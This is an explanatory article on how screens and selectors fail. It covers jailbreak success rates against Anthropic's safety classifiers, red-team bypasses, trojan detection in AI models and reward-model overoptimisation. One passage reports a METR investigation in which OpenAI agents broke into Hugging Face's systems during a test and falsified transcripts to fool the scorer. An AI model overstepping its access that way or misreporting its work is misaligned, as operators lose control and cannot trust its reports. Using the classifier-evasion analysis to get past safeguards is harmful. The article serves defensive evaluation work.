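*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the more general case in which using a predictor changes the data it receives, whether or not anyone is trying to game it. The usual response is to retrain on the new data, but using the retrained predictor changes the data again. Retraining can settle at a "performatively stable" predictor, which no other predictor would beat on the data that results from its use. A different predictor might still do better on the data that would result from its own use.

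The funder's threshold shows the difference. Suppose the funder starts at 6, learns the true quality of the proposals after each round, and raises the threshold by 0.1 whenever that would have reduced the errors in that round. At first, the edited proposals that score exactly 6 are all bad, so raising the threshold looks worthwhile. As it rises, more good authors have to edit too. At 7, half of the proposals exactly at the threshold are good, and a further rise would appear to reject more good proposals than bad ones. Retraining therefore stops at 7, where a fifth of the passing proposals are bad, although a threshold of 8 would let no bad proposals through. The funder can't learn this from the data, which don't show that good authors would edit their proposals further to reach 8.

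Perdomo and colleagues prove that under certain conditions retraining converges to a stable predictor with nearly the lowest possible loss. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), this framework assumes that the data change smoothly as the predictor changes, whereas strategic models start from what the contestants want. Smooth change is doubtful for attacks on a safety classifier, because an attacker who finds one kind of jailbreak blocked may switch to a completely different kind.

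### A hundred attempts

If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past a screen and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. In a thousand attempts, success is almost certain.

Real attempts are correlated, and an average of 1% can lead to very different results:

| How the 1% arises | Requests that succeed within 100 attempts |
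|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance on each attempt | 63% |
| One request in ten has a 10% chance, the rest have none | 10% |
| One request in a hundred always succeeds, the rest never do | 1% |

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why measured success rates rise more slowly than the independent calculation predicts. For any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. But many requests have a tiny chance of success on each attempt, and these account for most of the remaining failures. The average failure rate therefore shrinks roughly as a power of the number of attempts. If that power were 0.3, halving the failures would take ten times as many attempts.

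Correlation can also help the attacker. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues), which describes Anthropic's first system, uses a simple model in which a dangerous process takes many steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each. If only detailed answers were useful and the chances were independent, the attacker would get all the answers for a ten-step process 0.6% of the time. But a method that works for one step may work for the others, so Anthropic's tests concentrate on "universal" jailbreaks, which work on most or all of the questions in a dangerous field.

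Limiting the number of attempts per account makes repeated attempts harder. If an operator closes each account after five attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds with 4.9% of accounts. With twenty accounts, the chance of at least one success rises to 63%, so the protection depends on how hard it is to open new accounts.

Limited feedback can matter more than the number of attempts. Suppose 1% of attempts produce a correct answer and 4% produce a wrong one that looks right. An attacker who can't tell the correct answers from the wrong ones and acts on the first plausible answer will be right one time in five, however many attempts they make. Developers who select answers with an imperfect verifier face the same limit.

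### Tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Published error rates usually come from attacks that were not designed for the screen being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues report that they got past twelve published defences against jailbreaks and similar manipulation by adapting their attacks to each one.

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack the classifiers it uses to screen for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first test, about 183 active participants tried to get a model guarded by these classifiers to answer ten forbidden questions, for up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. An answer qualified if it earned at least half as many rubric points as an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports contained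 qualifying answers to all ten questions, although nine contained more than six. Many of the best reports relied more on weaknesses in the grading than in the classifiers, for instance with long answers that earned points without being especially useful.

However, the system in this test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy. A later version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

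Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automatic grader quickly showed them whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week. But real attackers may have more time, and they don't report what they find.

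Cunningham and colleagues compared four later systems by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that drew out answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight questions. The earlier design used separate classifiers for requests and answers. An "exchange classifier" reads the request and answer together, and the last two systems use one in a cascade.

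| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade with activation probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is the clearest improvement. Anthropic says the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Relative to the 0.073% in the table, the final system's 0.05% is a drop of about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused even less.

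The evidence that the final system is more robust is weaker. If it were as vulnerable per attempt as the separate classifiers, a result at least this good would occur about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and for the last two, Anthropic replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards. Some of these changes should have helped the attackers, who now received test questions with their grading rubrics and could earn up to $35,000. The final system may therefore be more robust than the raw comparison suggests.

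Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. The simpler cascade shows how much such a result depends on who does the testing. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for it either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Evading a screen can make the answers worse, a penalty like the one for changing features in Hardt and colleagues' model. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of selected GPQA science questions correctly. Under two attacks of the kind that had beaten the earlier classifiers, it scored 32.3% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues find the gap between the two attacks worrying because it suggests that attackers could develop others that do less damage to the answers.

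Both generations of tests also revealed faults outside the classifiers. One apparent universal jailbreak in the first test worked only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

### AI agents and their scorer

AI agents may also adapt to a screen without a person directing them to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, concludes that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts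 to check how they had obtained them. Some looked for ways to falsify the transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small-scale falsifications. METR notes that its investigators had only six days on site, and that OpenAI set the scope and could redact non-public information. There was also so much data that the investigators had to rely on AI agents of their own, which were often unreliable, and METR can't rule out that these agents misled it.

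### What can the operator do?

Keeping the screen secret helps only while attackers guess wrongly, and it can hurt honest people. If the funder's threshold were secretly 8 and everyone believed it was 6, the screen would stop all the bad proposals but also half of the good ones, whose authors would see no need to edit them. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies contestants who know only how likely each possible classifier is. It proves that deciding which possibilities the operator should reveal is NP-hard in general. Secrecy also becomes less effective with use, because every verdict reveals something about the screen. Anthropic described the system's architecture to the participants in its first test, so the result didn't depend on hiding the basic design.

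Randomising a screen's verdicts makes each one less informative to an attacker, but it also lets the attacker succeed by retrying. If a screen blocks a certain request 90% of the time at random, at least one of ten attempts will get through 65% of the time. An operator could avoid this by permanently assigning each account to one of two screens at random. An attack that beats only one screen would then fail on about half of the accounts. Running both screens on every request would stop that attack on all accounts, so randomising makes most sense when running both costs too much.

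Retraining can close a gap once somebody has found it. If attackers find a new gap every 30 days and the operator takes three days to notice and close it, the screen has an open gap 10% of the time. That may be acceptable for spam, but a single gap may be enough for someone who wants instructions for a weapon. The operator also has to find the gap by other means, because a successful attack doesn't trigger the screen.

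Failed attempts before a success usually trigger the classifiers, so Anthropic suggests investigating users who set them off repeatedly. With a false reject rate of 0.05%, an honest user who sends 1,000 requests has about a 1 in 5,800 chance of five or more false alarms if the alarms are independent, but often they won't be. A biologist whose ordinary work resembles what the classifiers are meant to detect could reach five in a day, so closing accounts automatically would punish some of the people with the best reasons to ask.

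Human reviewers can recognise such cases, and reviewing suspicious accounts should waste less of their time than reviewing single requests. But they will rarely see an attack that passes the screen. In the earlier example of 10 million candidates, 50 bad ones got through. A reviewer who read a random 10,000 of the candidates that passed would have about a 5% chance of seeing one of them.

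## Can a screen pick out good research ideas, designs or AI systems before they are tested?

Screens can improve the odds of finding a good research idea, molecule or AI system, but the gain shrinks when the candidates differ from the training examples. Researchers in these fields can eventually test the candidates by experiment, so the evidence depends less on another model's ratings.

### Which of two research ideas will work better?

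In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers. Each pair came from a single paper that reported results for both ideas on at least three benchmarks (standard tests), and the winner was the idea that did better on most of them. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it summaries of related papers. It picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Without fine-tuning, it picked the winner in 52%, and other general-purpose models of the time did no better.

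A predictor could also score well if it had access to the results. To prevent this, every test pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search for related papers excluded anything published after that date. The descriptions of the ideas left out all results.

Shortcuts are harder to rule out. The system doesn't seem to simply pick the newer idea, which would often work because papers usually report that their own method wins. Its accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead it either. Wen and colleagues then had a language model propose other features that the system might favour, such as mathematical complexity, and kept 289 of them. On average, accuracy was 81.3% when the winner had more of the feature and 68.5% when it didn't. The system therefore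 seems to rely on some of these features, though it still does much better than chance when the losing idea has more of them.

The system's lead over human experts could be due to chance. The researchers recruited 25 experts in natural language processing (NLP) and had five of them judge each of 45 difficult pairs. The majority of the five was right on 22 pairs and the system on 29. Choosing the best expert on each topic with hindsight gave 27. Each expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random.

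The strictest test used 35 unpublished ideas for prompting language models, half from an AI system and half from researchers. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the baseline it was meant to beat and removed ties, which left 33 pairs. The predictor was right on 21 of them, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The paper doesn't report how many of the new ideas beat their baselines. If 21 lost, always choosing the baseline would have done equally well.

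Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters. They collected 11,488 pairs from 724 public leaderboards for NLP benchmarks and kept 869 of the pairs for testing. One version of their model gave only a verdict, and another learned to reason in writing first. These are the shares of pairs they judged correctly, in per cent:

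| Test pairs | Verdict only | With reasoning | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same leaderboards as in training | 77.1 | 71.4 | 61.1 |
| Other fields, 2024 onwards | 45.7 | 49.1 | 46.0 |
| Wen and colleagues' test set | 63.4 | 67.5 | not reported |

The first row hardly tests forecasting, because the test ideas came from the same leaderboards and years as the training ideas, even though no idea appeared in both sets. A model could learn which kinds of method tend to win on a leaderboard and apply that to other entries. In the second row, which covers fields such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, the advantage over GPT-5 disappears or almost disappears.

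A score of 45.7% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. Both studies asked for each verdict twice, with the order of the ideas reversed, and counted inconsistent verdicts as wrong. Under this rule, a model that picks at random each time scores 25%, one that always picks the first idea scores zero, and one that picks an idea at random but picks the same idea in both orders scores 50%. On the first test set, the trained models were consistent on more than 85% of pairs. If they were as consistent on the second, the verdict-only model was right on at most 54% of the pairs it judged consistently.

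Readers can't use the written reasons to tell which verdicts to trust. The reasoning model in the table did best on both unfamiliar test sets, but its explanations often became superficial during training. One explanation, for example, was that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

### From pairs to a shortlist

Pairwise accuracy doesn't directly measure how well a model can pick the few ideas worth trying from hundreds of machine-generated ones. Mule and colleagues say they haven't yet tested their model for this purpose. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of what to expect.

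Suppose that the true quality of ideas and the screen's scores are both normally distributed, with a correlation of r. For two random ideas, the difference in score and the difference in quality then also have a correlation of r, and they have the same sign with probability

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

An accuracy of 64% therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.43. The top scorer's average quality is r times that of the best idea in the pool. For a pool of 200 ideas, this gives:

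| Pairwise accuracy | Quality of the top-ranked idea (standard deviations above average) | Chance that it is among the best 5% | How many of the 10 best ideas are in a shortlist of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5% | 1.0 |
| 54% | 0.34 | 10% | 1.5 |
| 64% | 1.17 | 30% | 3.3 |
| 71% | 1.68 | 52% | 4.9 |
| 100% | 2.75 | 100% | 10 |

So a screen that is right on 64% of pairs would roughly triple the number of excellent ideas in a shortlist, but it would miss two thirds of all the excellent ideas. It could still be well worth using, because at 103 hours per idea, trying 20 ideas would take about 2,000 hours, while trying all 200 would take about 20,000.

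The table may be too optimistic for real pools, because the test pairs were easier than the choices at the top of a ranking. Mule and colleagues left out pairs whose results differed by less than 0.8 standard deviations. Their verdict-only model was right on 71% of pairs about one standard deviation apart. If its errors are normally distributed, it should be right on 86% of pairs two standard deviations apart, which matches the measured figure. The same assumption implies an accuracy of 71% on random pairs, not 77%. The best two ideas out of 200 typically differ by only a third of a standard deviation, and the model would put them in the right order just 57% of the time. (The assumption fails for the widest gaps, where it predicts 95% and the model scored 85%.)

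However, a developer can compare each idea with many others and count its wins. This averages out errors that are specific to one pair, but not a consistent bias towards an idea. Neither study measures which kind of error is more common.

Both papers also suggest using their predictors as reward models to train systems that generate ideas. That would expose the predictors to the overoptimisation described earlier. Tests on ideas that weren't written to score highly can't show how well the predictors would withstand it.

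### Molecules from ever larger libraries

Drug discovery has the most laboratory evidence on what happens as a search covers more candidates. Traditional biochemical screening can handle about 2 million compounds, according to *vScreenML v2.0*, while one supplier offers about 29 billion that it could make to order. Researchers narrow these down with docking programs, which fit a computer model of each molecule into a protein's binding site and estimate how well it binds. A docking score is a proxy based mostly on physics and geometry rather than labelled examples, but selecting compounds by it raises the same problems as selecting by a learned predictor's score.

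Lyu and colleagues docked 138 million molecules against the D4 dopamine receptor, a protein in the brain. According to the review *G protein-coupled receptors*, the hit rate (the share of tested molecules that really bind) fell almost steadily as the docking scores got worse. Plotting hit rate against score shows whether the very best scores still predict binding. The researchers used this curve to estimate that 1 in 873 molecules in the library would bind at a concentration of one micromolar or less, a common standard for a promising drug lead. According to *Breakthroughs in Medicinal Chemistry*, they had 549 molecules made and tested, and at least 30, or about 1 in 18, met roughly that standard. Choosing molecules by eye from the high scorers produced stronger binders but no higher hit rate.

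*Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares two searches for molecules that bind to the same receptor, one through 7 million molecules and the other through 2.6 billion. The larger library contained about 200 times as many high-scoring molecules. Its hits bound more strongly, and some activated or suppressed the receptor at nanomolar concentrations, while none of the hits from the smaller library measurably affected the receptor's function. However, the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library, which they acknowledge was too few for a firm comparison.

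These results fit the theory of selection, in which true quality keeps rising with the score as long as extreme errors are rare enough. They don't guarantee a high hit rate for any particular protein. *Pharmacological Chaperones and Protein Conformational Diseases* cites an analysis of more than 400 virtual screening studies in which hit rates ranged from 1% to 40%.

Larger libraries also contain more molecules that score well only because of a flaw in the docking program. *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods* reports that docking scores improve with the logarithm of library size, while these artefacts become more likely. If one molecule in a million were an artefact that outscored every real binder, a library of 7 million would contain about 7 of them, but a library of 2.6 billion would contain about 2,600, enough to fill a shortlist of 1,000. Laboratory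 hit rates did not collapse in the studies above, but a hit rate from a library of 138 million molecules can't rule out a collapse at 100 billion.

### A screen for the screen

Docking itself is becoming too slow to screen every molecule that chemists can buy. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* puts the number listed for sale at close to 100 billion. Chemists therefore dock a sample and use the results to train a surrogate, a fast model that predicts the docking scores of the rest. In *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens*, for example, the surrogates were trained on 1 million docked molecules for each protein.

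A surrogate can reproduce docking results well. *Accelerating high-throughput virtual screening through molecular pool-based active learning* describes one that found 89.3% of the 50,000 best-scoring molecules in a library of 99 million after the researchers had docked only a small fraction of the library. But this figure measures agreement with docking, not with laboratory results. If 24% of the best-scoring molecules really bind, then 24% of the molecules selected by a perfect surrogate would bind. Its selection would also include the artefacts, since they have some of the best docking scores.

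Training a surrogate on laboratory measurements would remove one layer of error, but there are far fewer measurements than docking scores to learn from. Lyu and colleagues had 549 molecules synthesized, which took much more work than docking a million.

### Small errors near a boundary

A model can predict a quantity very accurately and still be a poor screen if many candidates lie close to the cutoff between good and bad. Materials scientists face this problem when they look for new crystals. A crystal is stable if its energy is no higher than that of any competing combination of materials with the same composition. Most hypothetical crystals fail this test, many of them narrowly.

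Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 hypothetical crystals, whose energies are spread evenly from 0.02 electronvolts (eV) per atom below the stability boundary to 0.98 above it. Only the 2,000 below the boundary are stable. A model predicts the energies with a normally distributed error of 0.03 eV per atom, and its predictions account for about 99% of the variation in energy between crystals. If the laboratory accepts every crystal that the model predicts to be stable, it gets about 1,260 stable crystals and 1,200 unstable ones, so almost half are false accepts.

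Nearly all of the 99% comes from telling clearly unstable crystals apart, which the laboratory doesn't need to do. Halving the error would still leave 29% of the accepted crystals unstable. A developer choosing between two models should therefore compare what share of each model's accepted crystals are stable, because the model with the smaller average error may not be the better screen.

### Designs outside the data

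A bad model can do only limited damage when it is used to search a library, because the candidates are fixed in advance, but this limit disappears when a designer uses the model to invent new candidates. In offline model-based optimisation, the designer trains a surrogate model on a fixed set of measurements, then searches for the design with the highest predicted value, and takes no further measurements until the search is over.

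Suppose a biologist has measured a protein with 0, 1, 2 and 3 changes to its sequence and found activities of 0, 1.8, 3.2 and 4.2. A straight line accounts for 98% of the variation in these measurements and predicts that each further change adds 1.4. An optimiser allowed up to ten changes will choose all ten, with a predicted activity of 14.2. But the measured gain shrank by 0.4 with each change. If that continues, activity peaks at 5.0 with five changes and is back to zero with ten. The optimiser will then have chosen a design no better than the unchanged protein and worse than all the others, and no test on proteins with 0 to 3 changes would have revealed this.

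A more flexible model might have fit the curve here, but it would have errors elsewhere, and the optimiser would tend to find them. The optimizer's curse concerns a fixed list of candidates, whereas here the designer can keep moving towards whatever the model overrates most.

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a further complication called feedback covariate shift. The relationship between a protein's sequence and its activity stays the same, but the designer uses the training data to choose new sequences. If one measurement is too high by chance, the model will overrate similar sequences, and the optimiser will propose more of them. The errors on the new designs are therefore related to the errors in the old measurements, so the usual methods for calculating prediction intervals do not work.

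### Hidden faults in whole AI models

A candidate can also be an entire AI model. Someone who downloads one may want to know whether it contains a trojan, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Ordinary tests won't reveal it unless they happen to include the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA to develop detectors for such models.

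The organisers trained clean and tampered models, so they knew which were which. In each round they released some labelled models for research teams to learn from and kept others for testing. Some detectors looked for statistical oddities in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Others tried to reconstruct the trigger by searching for inputs that produced suspicious behaviour.

Detectors often did very well within a round. One simple classifier that used only the models' weights reached an AUC of 0.96 to 1.00 in four of six rounds. In another round it scored 0.52, hardly better than chance, even though it had new models to train on and the models' task, detecting objects in images, was the same as in a round where it had scored 0.96. The best rival detector scored 0.93 in the round where this classifier failed, so the models contained evidence of tampering that the classifier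 missed.

Moving a detector between rounds without retraining was harder still. One team's detectors did well on third-round models but poorly on those from the second and fourth rounds, although all three rounds involved image classification. Another team's detectors became more general over time, and those it built for the fourth round also did well on the second and passably on the third. In a separate experiment with small image classifiers, a detector trained on one kind of trigger reached an AUC of up to 0.99 on another. Detectors can therefore transfer, but success in one round was poor evidence that a detector would work in others.

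How the organisers made the tampered models also affected the results. For one round with large language models, they included only trojans that worked at least 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors had a perfect AUC of 1.0. When these detectors were later tried on 12 models with less reliable trojans, results varied widely, and the worst detector fell to roughly chance. An attacker who can send many requests may be satisfied with a trojan that works only some of the time. In an earlier round on question answering, however, a similar change typically lowered detectors' AUC by less than 0.05.

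Some clean models had learned shortcuts of their own, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit these much like a planted trigger. Detectors often flagged these models. Whether that counts as a false reject depends on whether the buyer is looking for sabotage or for any exploitable weakness.

### How many systems make a sample?

A screen that judges whole systems gets only one label per system, however many questions each system answers. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test questions on each of 20 models, 10 clean and 10 tampered. The detector then has 200,000 answers to learn from, but only 10 examples of tampering. With so many answers from so few models, it can easily find a pattern that separates the two groups only by chance.

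Seven of the TrojAI rounds supplied between 120 and 288 training models each, which is a small dataset by machine learning standards, though a lot of models to train. Some later rounds supplied just one clean model and one tampered one, to imitate realistic conditions. Small samples also limit testing. If a detector caught all 12 tampered models in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. If it raised no false alarms on 60 clean models, its false alarm rate could still be almost 5%, which is too high for anyone checking thousands of downloads.

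Even these figures assume that the models are independent. The organisers trained models from scratch when they could, because models fine-tuned from the same original have similar weights and are easier to screen. Suppose 20 models are fine-tuned from each of 5 originals, and a detector's errors have a correlation of 0.5 among models with the same original. Testing the detector on all 100 models then measures its error rate about as precisely as testing it on 10 independent models.

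The same applies to predictors of how well an AI system will perform. Some forecast a benchmark score from a written description, an approach that Mule and colleagues attribute to Park and colleagues. Others could forecast whether a given system will succeed at a given task. With 10 systems and 1,000 tasks, a developer has 10,000 results to learn from. But if the developer sets aside a random tenth of the results for testing, every system will appear in both the training and the test data, so the predictor only has to fill gaps in the results of systems it was trained on. To find out whether it works on a new system, the developer has to leave whole systems out of the training data, and there are only 10 systems to test on.

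People usually want forecasts for systems stronger than any in the data, so a fair test of a forecasting method would hold out the strongest systems rather than a random selection. Suppose four successive systems solve about 1%, 2%, 4% and 8% of the tasks in a benchmark. One forecaster assumes that the success rate doubles each time, and another that the odds of success double. Their predictions for these four systems differ by at most about half a percentage point, but three systems later, the first predicts 64% and the second 39%. Adding test questions would make the four known scores more precise, but it couldn't show which pattern, if either, will hold for unbuilt systems.

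## Which changes to the screen or the selection rule help?

Several repairs work, but each only against some kinds of error. Combining screens cancels the errors that differ between them but leaves the ones they share. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every repair for verifiers against a single kind of error. Only seven studies had tested a defence against exploitable false accepts while a generator was training.

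### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of k scores has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Adding models shrinks the second term but not the first. In the earlier example, where quality and error both had a standard deviation of 1, the top scorer among a thousand candidates had a true quality of 2.29. Averaging five models with independent errors would raise this to 2.96. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models would raise it only to 2.56, and adding more models could not raise it above 2.65.

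Averaging is also vulnerable to a single extreme score. Suppose five reward models give a useless response scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11, and a decent response a score of 2 each. The useless response has the higher average, 3 against 2. Worst-case scoring uses the lowest of the five scores, so the decent response wins by 2 to 1. A variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance of the scores from their average. With a multiple of 0.5, the useless response drops to −5 and the decent one stays at 2. But worst-case scoring can be too cautious. An excellent response with scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1 would lose to the decent one under worst-case scoring, but would win by 3 to 2 under the variance penalty.

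*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared these three rules in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a larger reward model as the gold standard. Each ensemble had five small reward models, trained on the same data from different random starting points. In selecting the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles reached final gold scores up to about 30% higher than single models. The gain rose to as much as 75% when the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25% of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement between people. With the mislabelled data, plain averaging overoptimised, but the two cautious rules did not.

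In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty on divergence. Stopping it with a single reward model required a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered the final quality. Ensembles added to the gains from larger reward models and more data.

Ensembles did less well with labels from people. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model, as in the earlier study, with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. In summarising Reddit posts, best-of-N selection with a single reward model beat the original generator on 85.3% of prompts, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining to 90%. Few developers could afford separate pretraining.

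Even in the more diverse ensembles, members shared flaws. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of a chatbot's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward models had learned from people's preferences. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member rewarded these changes, so a cautious rule had no disagreement to penalise.

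The two studies probably differ because of the kind of error involved. Random mistakes in the labels affect each reward model differently, so combining models removes much of the effect. But if people slightly prefer longer summaries, every model can learn from the same data that length is good, and all of them will overrate summaries far longer than any they trained on. Eisenstein and colleagues also found more reward hacking when they used a judge that had not been trained on the same preference data, which suggests that testing a fix with an evaluator trained on the same data as the screen can make the fix look more effective than it is.

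Worst-case scoring also requires the ensemble's members to score from a common baseline. Training a reward model fixes only the differences between scores, so one member may score every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the others do. The lowest score then always comes from that member, and the ensemble is no better than a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

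Later work has reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single model with three output layers, each giving its own score. This model reached a gold score similar to that of three separate models and needed one pass through the training data instead of three. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), another study found that ensembles resist reward hacking better if each member has small trained adjustments throughout the network rather than only its own output layer. The members of such ensembles still share a pretrained model, so these designs are unlikely to fix the error patterns that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

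### Asking more judges

A developer can also collect several verdicts from LLM judges and accept a candidate if most are favourable. If the judges erred independently, a large enough panel of reasonably good ones would almost never be wrong. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judges.

The same paper gives the exact condition under which voting lowers precision. Let T₁ and F₁ be the chances that a single verdict accepts a correct answer and a wrong one, and let Tₖ and Fₖ be the same chances for a majority of k verdicts. If a share p of all candidates are correct, the share of accepted candidates that are correct is

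pTₖ / (pTₖ + (1 − p)Fₖ) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × (Fₖ/Tₖ)).

Since p stays the same, only the ratio Fₖ/Tₖ matters. Precision therefore falls exactly when

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁,

which means that voting multiplies the false accepts by more than it multiplies the correct accepts. As shown earlier, this precision also caps the success rate when the developer draws many candidates.

In the paper's example, 40% of candidates are correct. A judge has a 75% chance of accepting each answer in one group, which makes up 60% of the wrong answers, and a 5% chance of accepting each of the rest. A single judge therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, while a very large panel accepts 60%, because it accepts all of the first group and none of the second. If every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers, voting doesn't change T, the share of correct answers accepted, and precision falls from 56% to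 50%. If each correct answer instead has a 60% chance of passing on each verdict, a large panel accepts all of them, and precision rises from 46% to 53% even though more wrong answers pass.

Real judges showed both patterns. On MATH-500, replacing one verdict with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The rate for wrong answers rose proportionally more, so the condition holds, but the success rate changed by at most 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, voting cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the rate for correct ones by 7%. The success rate rose by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

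Collecting more verdicts can still be a poor use of a limited budget. When a verdict used as much of the budget as a new candidate, always collecting nine verdicts on GPQA did 3.8 points worse than the best plan for each budget, while always collecting one did 2.6 points worse. A developer can estimate the right number of verdicts by running the judges on a few dozen labelled candidates for each question in a sample.

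Statistical corrections for the judges' shared errors have had mixed results. Gupta and Joshi cite two studies. In one, the correction beat majority voting on most benchmarks. In the other, it closed at most 11% of the gap between the real judges and independent ones.

### Penalising uncertain scores

A developer who has only one reward model, and so can't measure disagreement between models, can still measure how strongly a selection rule favours particular outputs. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bases a cautious selection rule on this measurement.

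Let C be the ratio of an output's probability after selection to its probability before, averaged over the selected outputs. If a rule picks at random from the best-scoring 1% of outputs, each of them becomes 100 times as likely, so C is 100. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on outputs before selection. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the scores of the selected outputs are too high by at most √C × ε on average.

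With an ε of 0.1 and a C of 100, the limit is one point. A reward model would reach this limit if it were exactly right about 99% of outputs and overrated each of the selected 1% by one point. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, since Huang and colleagues prove that any selection rule will, in some cases, fall short of a rule with concentration C by at least a quarter of √C × ε.

The proposed remedy maximises the average score minus a penalty proportional to C. In the solution, outputs that score below a cutoff get zero probability, and the probability of each output above it grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. The method draws outputs from the generator and accepts each with a probability that matches this rule.

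Suppose 10% of outputs are good and score 1, 0.1% are worthless but score 2 because of a glitch, and the rest are worthless and score 0. Best-of-N selection submits a good output 95% of the time with 50 candidates, but only 37% with 1,000. With a penalty of 0.025 × C, the cautious rule submits a good output 97% of the time, and drawing more candidates does no harm. But this result depends on the size of the penalty relative to the scoring errors. If the penalty were fifty times smaller, or if the glitched outputs scored 100, the rule would submit only glitched outputs.

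In Huang and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-N selection rose and then fell as N increased, while the cautious rule's accuracy did not fall. In several tests the cautious rule also reached a higher peak. Under some conditions, though, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is in theory just as good, so part of the cautious rule's benefit is that the developer doesn't have to find the right N, although they do have to choose the size of the penalty.

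### Softer selection and the right place to stop

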